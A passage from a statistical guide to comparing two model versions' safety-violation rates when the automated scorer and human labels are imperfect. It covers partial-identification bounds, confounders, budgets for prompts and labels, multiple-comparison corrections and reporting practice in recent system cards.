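The specificity may differ between the versions, so either rate for A can go with either rate for B. The lowest possible effect is 4.5% − 6.5% = −2.0 points, and the highest is 7.9% − 3.1% = +4.8 points. The data therefore don't determine whether B is safer or more dangerous than A.

If sensitivity also has a range, the limits for each version are

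$$\theta^L=\frac{f+Sp^L-1}{Se^U+Sp^L-1},\qquad \theta^U=\frac{f+Sp^U-1}{Se^L+Sp^U-1},$$

where $L$ and $U$ mark the lowest and highest values. The evaluator cuts both limits off at 0% and 100%. The effect then lies between

$$\Delta^L=\theta_B^L-\theta_A^U\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Delta^U=\theta_B^U-\theta_A^L.$$

Letting sensitivity vary from 85% to 95% would widen the range only to between −2.7 and +5.5 points. The three-point uncertainty in specificity affects the range far more than the ten-point uncertainty in sensitivity.

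*Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data* (Molinari, 2008) writes the general problem as a system of linear equations, with the probabilities of each kind of error in a matrix. For yes-or-no labels, this is the familiar formula for the flagged rate. The evaluator sets limits on the matrix entries and keeps every violation rate that would produce the observed flagged rate under at least one matrix within those limits. The same method works for a scorer with three grades, such as refusal, partial answer and full compliance, but the matrix then has nine entries and a computer has to search for the highest and lowest possible rates.

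The range depends on the assumption that the two specificities can differ. If the evaluator assumed that they were equal but unknown, both ends of the range would be about +1.4 points, and it would exclude the true effect of −2. A tipping point is often easier to judge than a range. In this example, the effect reaches zero when B's specificity is about 1.2 points below A's. A gap of that size is plausible, since OpenAI Moderation's specificity differed by 4.7 points between two Llama models in the human check by Wan and colleagues.

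Some analysts assume only a cap on the overall share of wrong labels. *Estimating Income Poverty in the Presence of Missing Data and Measurement Error* (2009) combined such a cap with other assumptions to bound poverty rates in ten European countries and test comparisons between them. If at most a share $\lambda$ of each version's labels are wrong, each rate can move by up to $\lambda$ in either direction and the effect by up to $2\lambda$. The bounds on the 1.2-point difference in flagged rates therefore exclude zero only if $\lambda$ is below 0.6%.

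### Adding sampling error

The ends of the range are also estimates. If each flagged rate comes from 2,000 responses on the target mix, each end has a standard error of about 1.19 points. Extending the range by 1.96 standard errors on each side gives an interval from −4.3 to +7.1 points. Intervals built this way cover the whole true range in at least 95% of studies.

Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, point out that an evaluator may only want to cover the true effect, which is a single value somewhere in the range. When the range is wide, the true effect can be close to only one end, so the interval can realistically miss it in only one direction. A multiplier of 1.645 is then enough, and the interval runs from −4.0 to +6.7. Their general interval is

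$$\bigl[\hat\Delta^L-C\,SE_L,\;\hat\Delta^U+C\,SE_U\bigr],$$

where $C$ solves

$$\Phi\!\left(C+\frac{\hat\Delta^U-\hat\Delta^L}{\max(SE_L,SE_U)}\right)-\Phi(-C)=0.95.$$

The multiplier is 1.96 when the range is a single point and 1.68 when it is one standard error wide. Using 1.645 every time would reduce coverage to 90% for a very narrow range. It would also make the interval shorter when the evaluator went from knowing the scorer's error rates to being slightly unsure of them.

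Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that this result implicitly requires the width of the range to be known much more precisely than its ends when the range is close to a point. The running example meets this condition because the assumed limits largely fix the width, and its standard error is only 0.04 points. The condition can fail when the two ends come from separate noisy estimates. Stoye's alternative interval for that case can be empty, which would suggest that the assumptions conflict with the data.

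If the limits on specificity come from a small labelled sample, they are also uncertain. One safe approach is to combine limits that jointly hold with 97.5% confidence with a 97.5% interval for the remaining sampling error, so that the chance of missing the true effect is at most 5%.

### Choosing the limits

Evaluators often know only that a scorer is at least so good. For this case, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, derive bounds from a minimum sensitivity $a$ and a minimum specificity $b$:

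$$\max\left\{0,\frac{f+b-1}{b}\right\}\le\theta\le\min\left\{1,\frac fa\right\}.$$

If sensitivity is at least 90% and specificity at least 92%, A's violation rate lies between 2.7% and 11.7%, B's between 4.0% and 13.0%, and the effect between −7.7 and +10.2 points. The earlier range was much narrower mainly because it excluded specificities above 95%, and an evaluator needs evidence for that upper limit as well as for the minimums.

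Bounding sensitivity and specificity is safer than bounding the probability that a flag is correct, because a bound on that probability already assumes something about the rate being estimated. For example, assuming that at least half of A's flags are correct means assuming that A's violation rate is at least 5.3%. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) makes the same argument for medical tests.

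Human labels may also be missing for one kind of response. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) lets the success rate for those responses take any value from 0 to 100%. In its example, 20% of an AI agent's attempts were of a kind without usable calibration labels, and the remaining attempts contributed 44.5 percentage points to the agent's overall success rate. The overall rate therefore lay between 44.5% and 64.5%. Extrapolating from the labelled kinds gave 43.1%, which is outside that range. The true rate was 52.5%.

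Reporting only the midpoint discards this information. In the running example, the midpoint is +1.4 points, the same wrong answer that shared calibration gave. Ameur and colleagues rank one system above another only if its lowest possible rate is above the other's highest. In 1,000 simulations with intervals centred slightly off the true values, this rule always gave ranges that contained every system's true rank. Ranking by midpoints gave every system its true rank in 3.7% of the simulations.

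### A confounder that nobody recorded

Suppose the scorer is perfect, but nobody recorded the attackers' skill. The standardised rates are 6.5% for A and 4.5% for B. If A's prompts came from more skilled attackers, B may be no safer than A. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong such a confounder would have to be to explain B's lower rate.

The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, answers on a ratio scale. If $RR$ is the larger rate divided by the smaller,

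$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

Here $RR$ is 1.44 and $E$ is 2.25. Skilled attackers could explain the whole improvement if they were 2.25 times as common among A's prompts as among B's, within each prompt category, and raised the violation rate by a factor of 2.25. If one ratio is smaller, the other has to be larger. Ratios of about 1.4 would be enough to make the confidence interval include no effect.

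The evaluator has to judge whether such a confounder is plausible, and can use the confounder already in the logs as a benchmark. Adversarial prompts were four times as common in B's log as in A's, and they raised the violation rate at least tenfold. An unrecorded feature with much weaker associations could still explain away the result.

Omitted-variable bounds, in the form that Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett published in 2020, use shares of variance. The largest possible bias in a linear regression is

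$$SE\sqrt{df\,\frac{R_Y^2\,R_D^2}{1-R_D^2}},$$

where $df$ is the residual degrees of freedom. $R_D^2$ is the share of the remaining variation in which version answered that the confounder would explain, and $R_Y^2$ is the same share for violations. The linear regression on the two logs gave an effect of −1.73 points, and a confounder that explained 3.7% of each could reduce that to zero. Prompt category explains about 12% of the variation in version and 8% of the variation in violations.

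A concrete scenario may be easier to assess than a share of variance in a yes-or-no outcome, which few people have intuitions about. If attacker skill matters only for adversarial prompts, and these make up a quarter of the target mix, skill must account for a difference of 8 percentage points on those prompts to explain a 2-point effect overall. This could happen if skilled attackers' success rate was 20 points higher than that of other attackers, and the share of adversarial prompts they wrote was 40 points higher for A than for B.

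John Ioannidis and colleagues criticised E-values in 2019, partly because the formula only converts the estimated effect to another scale and no agreed threshold separates a strong result from a weak one. Analysts can call an E-value of 2.25 large or small depending on whether they like the result. Assumed limits on scorer error are just as easy to adjust. An evaluator who narrowed the range for specificity from 92–95% to 93–94% would get an effect between +0.3 and +2.5 points and could report that B was more dangerous. Evaluators should therefore justify their limits and write them down before seeing the flagged rates, and publish the tipping point so that readers can judge for themselves.

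### Random label flips

Some evaluators instead flip a share of the scorer's labels at random and check whether the results change. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *XL-SafetyBench* for a benchmark covering ten countries. Their judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with human annotators on 82.9% of 700 jailbreak responses. They ran 1,000 simulations with flips based on the observed disagreement, and also tried higher error rates. The model rankings were stable, with average rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. Choi and colleagues say this supports robustness to random errors but doesn't rule out systematic bias.

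The caveat matters because random flips are very unlikely to change the models' order. Flipping every label with the same probability $e$ acts like a scorer with the same error rate on every model, so on average it multiplies each difference by $1-2e$ and keeps the order. The ten leading models in the benchmark had attack success rates from 2.8% to 98.8%, and most of the gaps between them were far too large for random flips to reverse.

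In the running example, B's flagged rate is 1.2 points higher than A's, although B is safer. Randomly flipping 5% of the labels would shrink the average difference to about 1.05 points. B would still look worse in about 94% of simulations, so the test would seem to confirm the wrong conclusion.

A better simulation draws a separate specificity for each version and recalculates the corrected effect. If each specificity is drawn uniformly from 92% to 95%, B comes out safer in about 18% of draws. The sign of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the 18% depends on the assumed distribution and isn't evidence about how likely B is to be safer.

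### Agreement among scorers

Using several scorers is also a weak check, because they can make the same mistakes. Choi and colleagues compared three judges on 500 jailbreak responses. Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.84, but with the human annotators at only 0.59 and 0.69. If the human labels were correct and the two judges erred independently, the kappa between the judges would be roughly the product of those two figures, or 0.4. The judges may share errors, or they may both be right where the human was wrong. One person per country labeled the responses, so we can't tell from these data which explanation is right.

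With three scorers and independent errors, an evaluator could estimate the violation rate without any human labels. The covariance between the verdicts of scorers $j$ and $k$ would be

$$\theta(1-\theta)J_jJ_k,$$

and the three covariances, together with one three-way moment, determine the violation rate and each scorer's $J$. Ameur and colleagues show what happens when the errors are related. In a simulated example with a true rate of 52.5%, the formula gave 50.2%. Allowing for as much dependence as the simulation contained gave a range from 41.3% to 59.7%. That allowance has to come from human labels or another outside source, because the scorers' verdicts alone can't reveal how much error they share.

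Without a limit on the error that scorers share, their verdicts cannot narrow the range of possible violation rates. Chen and colleagues prove this by supposing that the scorers produce the same mix of verdicts on violations as on harmless responses. Any pattern of agreement is then compatible with every violation rate from 0 to 100%. Adding models or asking one model repeatedly doesn't help, but outside calibration does. When calibration is available, the evaluator should record which scorer gave each verdict instead of just counting votes. Recording this roughly halved the width of the range in an application to toxic text with three named models.

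Rewording one judge's instructions has similar limits. Zhang suggests benchmarks could report the range of harmful rates across several wordings. In 84% of resamples, at least two of the 12 wordings disagreed about whether GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 was safer, so using a single wording would have hidden this uncertainty. The true rate could still lie outside the range if every wording made the judge too harsh.

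### When people disagree about the labels

Human labels contain errors too, and the usual interval ignores them. Kunz, Augustin and Küchenhoff (2010), in *Partially Identified Prevalence Estimation under Misclassification using the Kappa Coefficient*, derive bounds from the agreement between two raters when nobody knows the truth. They assume that both raters have the same sensitivity and specificity, do better than chance and err independently. If a share $p$ of the labels are positive and the raters' kappa is $\kappa$, then

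$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/\kappa}\;\le\;\theta\;\le\;\frac{p}{p+\kappa(1-p)}.$$

Kunz and colleagues applied this method to dental examinations of 3,378 six-year-olds in Belgium. Examiners recorded tooth decay in 11.8% of the children, which gives an ordinary 95% interval of about 10.6% to 13.0%. But the examiners' kappa was only 0.58, so the true rate could lie between 7.2% and 18.8%. Adding sampling error widened that range to 5.7%–21.9%.

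In the running example, suppose that human annotators find violations in 6.5% of A's responses and 4.5% of B's. With a kappa of 0.84 on both versions, the effect lies between −3.8 and −0.2 points before accounting for sampling error. With a kappa of 0.70, the range is −5.8 to +1.7, so the sign is no longer certain. If the annotators misread the criterion in the same way, they will agree on wrong labels, and both ranges will be too narrow.

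Evaluators can also bound how much disputed responses could change the estimated effect. Suppose annotators label 500 responses from each version, find 28 clear violations for A and 18 for B, and can't agree on ten responses from each. If the disputed responses could count differently for the two versions, the effect (B's violation rate minus A's) lies between −4 and 0 percentage points. If the same rule applies to both versions, the effect is −2 points whether the disputed responses all count as violations or none do. Annotators are more likely to apply the same rule if the two versions' responses are mixed and they can't see which version wrote each one, although differences in style may still influence them.

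When each annotator labels many responses, an unusually strict one shifts those labels in the same direction. The evaluator should have several annotators label each response, and resample annotators as well as prompt families in the bootstrap. With only three annotators, resampling them is unreliable, so it is better to report the effect separately for each annotator.

Errors in the human labels also affect the scorer's estimated sensitivity and specificity. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that the possible values of sensitivity and specificity then depend on each other. An evaluator who treats them as separate ranges will include impossible combinations and get an unnecessarily wide range for the violation rate.

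## Sample sizes and the final report

The two logs from the running example can now go through the whole analysis at once. The scorer has 90% sensitivity on both versions, but its specificity is 95% on A and 92% on B. People have labelled 100 violations and 400 non-violations from each version. The evaluator standardises each flagged rate to the target mix, corrects it with that version's own error rates, and works out the variance:

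| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate, plain prompts | 6.7% | 8.8% |
| Flagged rate, adversarial prompts | 22.0% | 20.3% |
| Flagged rate on the target mix | 10.5% | 11.7% |
| Corrected violation rate | 6.5% | 4.5% |
| Variance from the scored prompts (squared points) | 1.01 | 0.75 |
| Variance from the human labels (squared points) | 1.49 | 2.52 |

The effect is 4.5% − 6.5% = −2.0 points. The logs and calibration sets are separate, so the four variances can be added, which gives 5.77. The standard error is √5.77 = 2.40 points, and the 95% interval runs from −6.7 to +2.7 points.

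The estimate is right, but the interval is too wide to settle which version is safer. About 70% of the variance comes from the human labels and 30% from the scored prompts, so collecting more of only one of them doesn't help enough:

| Data | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|
| As above | −6.7 to +2.7 |
| Ten times the prompts | −6.0 to +2.0 |
| Ten times the labels | −4.9 to +0.9 |
| Ten times both | −3.5 to −0.5 |

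Getting these 500 labels per version may also require reading more than 500 responses from each. Someone reading random responses on the target mix would need to read about 1,500 from A and 2,200 from B to find 100 violations in each.

Choosing more carefully which responses to label can narrow the interval nearly as much as collecting ten times the data. Suppose people label every flagged response in the logs and use the rest of the 500 labels on randomly chosen passed responses, sampling those to adversarial prompts more heavily. If the analysis weights the labels to account for this selection, the typical interval would be about −3.8 to −0.2. The weak point is again the violations that the scorer missed. People would read about 180 of A's passed responses to plain prompts and usually find no violations, but A's overall rate could still be 1.4 points higher than estimated. An evaluator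 who uses this design should report that limit too.

### One error rate for both kinds of prompt

As a simplification, the calculation above applies a single sensitivity and specificity to all of a version's responses, plain or adversarial. If specificity were actually 4 points lower on adversarial prompts, and each version's labelled non-violations had the same prompt mix as its log, the estimated effect would be about −3.2 points instead of −2.0. A's labels would come mostly from plain prompts, so its estimated specificity would be too high, while B's would be too low.

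The evaluator can test the assumption by comparing sensitivity and specificity between categories, or by repeating Landesberg and Narayan's test of the average error within each category. But A's 400 labelled non-violations would include only about 33 from adversarial prompts, so a comparison would miss a 4-point gap at least four times out of five. Drawing the responses for labelling in the target mix is safer, because the average error rates are then right for the overall effect even if the scorer does worse on adversarial prompts.

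### The smallest effect worth detecting

Before collecting data, an evaluator should choose the smallest effect worth detecting, based on what people would do about an effect of that size. If a service receives a million prompts a day, a change of half a percentage point in the violation rate means 5,000 more or fewer violations a day, and someone has to decide whether that would delay a release.

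For an 80% chance that a 95% interval excludes zero, the true effect must be about

$$(1.96+0.84)\times SE(\hat\Delta)=2.8\times SE(\hat\Delta).$$

With the standard error of 2.40 points, the smallest detectable effect is 6.7 points, so the study was unlikely to detect a 2-point improvement. Detecting one would take a standard error of 0.71 points, which requires about 11 times as many prompts and labels. A 1-point effect would take about 45 times as many, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample. Landesberg and Narayan give the same rule for comparing two independent estimates with equal standard errors, where the smallest detectable difference is about four times either standard error.

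With a perfect scorer and unrelated prompts in the target mix, about 1,850 prompts per version would be enough for a 2-point effect. If the prompts came in families of 20 rewordings with a correlation of 0.3 within each family, the evaluator would need about 6.7 times as many. Miller gives formulas for planning an evaluation.

If the provider has withdrawn A, no more prompts can be run on it, and no budget may be large enough to narrow the interval as far as needed. Even with unlimited labels and unlimited prompts for B, the limited number of scored prompts from A would keep the Rogan–Gladen interval at about ±2 points.

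### Dividing a budget between prompts and labels

Let $n$ be the number of scored responses per version and $m$ the number of human labels. If the two sources of variance are separate, the total is

$$V=\frac{a}{n}+\frac{b}{m},$$

where $a$ and $b$ measure how noisy each source is. Let $c_S$ be the cost of generating and scoring one response and $c_Y$ the cost of one label. Landesberg and Narayan show that, for a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

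$$\frac mn=\sqrt{\frac{c_S}{c_Y}}\times\sqrt{\frac ba}.$$

In the running example, $a$ is 1.76 × 2,000 = 3,520 and $b$ is 4.01 × 500 = 2,005. Suppose a scored response costs $0.02 and a human label costs $2. The best ratio is then

$$\sqrt{0.01}\times\sqrt{0.57}=0.075,$$

or about one label for every 13 responses. The original design has one for every four and costs $1,040 per version. The same money would buy about 6,080 responses and 460 labels, and narrow the interval to between −6.4 and +2.4.

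The budget is best split when the labels' share of the variance equals their share of the spending. An evaluator should buy more labels if their share of the variance is larger than their share of the spending, and run more prompts if it is smaller. Here, labels cause 70% of the variance but take 96% of the money, so the evaluator should run more prompts. If each response came from a long agent task that cost $0.50, labels would still cause 70% of the variance but take only half the money, so the evaluator should label more. The best ratio would then be about one label for every 2.7 responses.

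In Landesberg and Narayan's example, which used 1,000 prompts and 50 trusted labels, calibration accounted for 90% of the variance. Each trusted label came from GPT-5 and cost about 16 times as much as a score from the cheap judge. Under the rule, the best share of responses to label was 17% instead of 5%. By their formula, that change would make the interval about 13% narrower for the same money. Human labels usually cost far more than GPT-5's, which lowers the best share.

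The gains are modest in all three cases because the variance changes slowly near the best split. The total budget and the choice of responses to label matter more than the split. The rule also assumes that each new prompt adds new information, an assumption that fails if the evaluator only adds rewordings of the same ten jailbreaks.

### Correcting for many comparisons

One evaluation often produces many intervals. Anthropic's harmful-request test covers 16 policy areas. If two versions were equally safe in all of them and the results were independent, the chance that at least one 95% interval would exclude zero is

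$$1-0.95^{16}=56\%.$$

An evaluator who reported only the area with the largest change would probably be reporting noise. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of models; ten models, for example, make 45 pairs.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. For 16 comparisons, each interval becomes a 99.7% interval, which extends 2.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of 1.96. The chance that at least one interval misses its true value is then at most 5%, whether or not the results are independent. The intervals are about 50% wider, and restoring their original width takes 2.3 times as much data.

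The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among the differences that the evaluator reports as real. The evaluator sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac kM\,q,$$

and reports the first $k$ differences. With $q$ = 5% and 16 comparisons, suppose the smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.008 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.2. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0031, so only the first difference passes. Benjamini–Hochberg's thresholds for the first four are 0.0031, 0.0063, 0.0094 and 0.0125, so it keeps three. Landesberg and Narayan recommend it when a study compares more than five configurations, with $q$ between 5% and 20%.

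Ordinary 95% intervals around those three differences would still be too narrow, because the evaluator picked them for being large. Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proposed a correction in 2005 that widens the intervals. With three differences selected out of 16, each interval should have a confidence level of 1 − (3/16) × 5%, or about 99.1%.

These corrections reduce false alarms but make real regressions easier to miss, and in a safety evaluation a missed regression may be the worse mistake. A reasonable compromise is to name one main comparison in advance and leave it uncorrected. The evaluator can treat surprising results in the other categories as tentative and retest them on new prompts. The evaluator should count every comparison anyone tried, including unpublished ones that used a different judge prompt. Adding prompts until the interval excludes zero is also a form of repeated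 testing.

### What to report

Fiedler proposes a checklist for evaluations that use a language model as judge. It asks whether the results are corrected, whether the models shared a calibration set, and what randomness the interval represents. A comparison of two versions also needs details about the prompts and the conditions. The table fills in each item for the running example:

| Item | Error it exposes | Entry for the running example |
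|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | Results that answer different questions | Change in violation rate, one attempt per prompt, judged by human label |
| Prompt mix | Confounding by harder or easier prompts | A 90% plain, B 60% plain; both standardised to 75% |
| What else differed between versions | An effect of dates, hosting or filters that looks like an effect of the model | Dates of each log, settings and filters |
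| Cluster unit | Rewordings counted as separate evidence | None; responses assumed unrelated |
| Scorer version | A change of scorer that looks like a change of model | One frozen scorer, with its exact version and instructions |
| Sensitivity for each version | Violations missed more often on one version | A and B: 90% (83% to 94%) |
| Specificity for each version | More false alarms on one version | A: 95% (92% to 97%); B: 92% (89% to 94%) |
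| What the interval includes | Missing sources of error, or a standard error mistaken for a 95% interval | 95%; sampling of prompts and of labels |
| Number of comparisons | A chance result picked from many | One, chosen in advance |

The overlap between the specificity intervals in the table does not justify sharing one calibration set. Publishing the counts behind each rate would let readers redo the correction.

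Fiedler advises evaluators to weaken their claim when the scorer looks unreliable, rather than pick the estimator with the most favourable answer. In the running example, the evaluator could say that the data are compatible with an improvement of nearly 7 points or a deterioration of nearly 3, but not that B is safer or that the two versions are equally safe.

### Reporting in 2026

Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, writes that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers conducted any statistical tests, a figure often cited to show how rarely AI researchers report uncertainty. It comes from *Measuring what Matters*, in which Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 16.0% used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare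 results. That category is broader than statistical tests alone, so the share of papers that conducted tests could be lower than 16%.

The 16% figure depends on imperfect labels. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their average agreement across the categorical questions was only 0.52 on a kappa-type scale. The full set of papers also covers many kinds of benchmark, and only 8.1% concerned alignment. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that cites the figure correctly, adds that the figure doesn't mean all the reported differences are noise.

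Error bars have since become more common, but they often lack a proper label. Arawjo found that AI companies usually plot one standard error on each side, which covers the true value only about 68% of the time, so a reader who expects 95% will be overconfident. Anthropic labels the error bars on some of its benchmark charts as coming from bootstrap sampling "within problems" but gives no confidence level. Taken literally, this method keeps the set of problems fixed, so the bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

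The notes under the harmful-request tables in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 also don't define ±, which could mean one standard error or a 95% interval. Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was 1.67 points below Opus 5's. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for that gap is 0.9 to 2.4 points if ± means a 95% interval, and 0.2 to 3.1 points if it means one standard error. Both intervals exclude zero, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the decline, but the size of the decline is much less certain if ± means one standard error.

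The error bars also seem to come from an approximation that works badly when violations are rare. On child safety, Fable 5.1 scored 99.90% ± 0.15 points, a range that extends past 100%, and perfect scores have no error bar. The tables give no error rates for the grader. A new multi-turn test of influence operations has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. If conversations in the same scenario had a correlation of 0.3, the correct standard error would be almost twice the one that treats all conversations as independent, so readers need to know whether the analysis grouped conversations by scenario.

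OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra and METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol are clearer about the confidence level, since both label their intervals as 95%. The intervals don't account for OpenAI's use of attacks aimed at older models or METR's choice of how to score cheating, but both organisations disclose these problems.

Official guidance covers part of the checklist. NIST announced a draft guide to automated benchmarks in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and sought comments on it until 31 March 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft names two sources of variation, the model's random answers and the choice of test items, but not scorer error. The draft also warns that an analysis may not account for prompt format or the test environment. The Princeton researchers ask evaluators to publish how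 much results on each task vary between runs, which would let readers separate the two sources of variation.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, goes further on scoring in *Best Practice* (2026). The guide tells evaluators to use the same grader for every model, check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample, and balance statistical power against cost when choosing the number of items and trials. However, it mainly covers capability tests. It excludes red-team and refusal testing, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't apply to most comparisons of violation rates.
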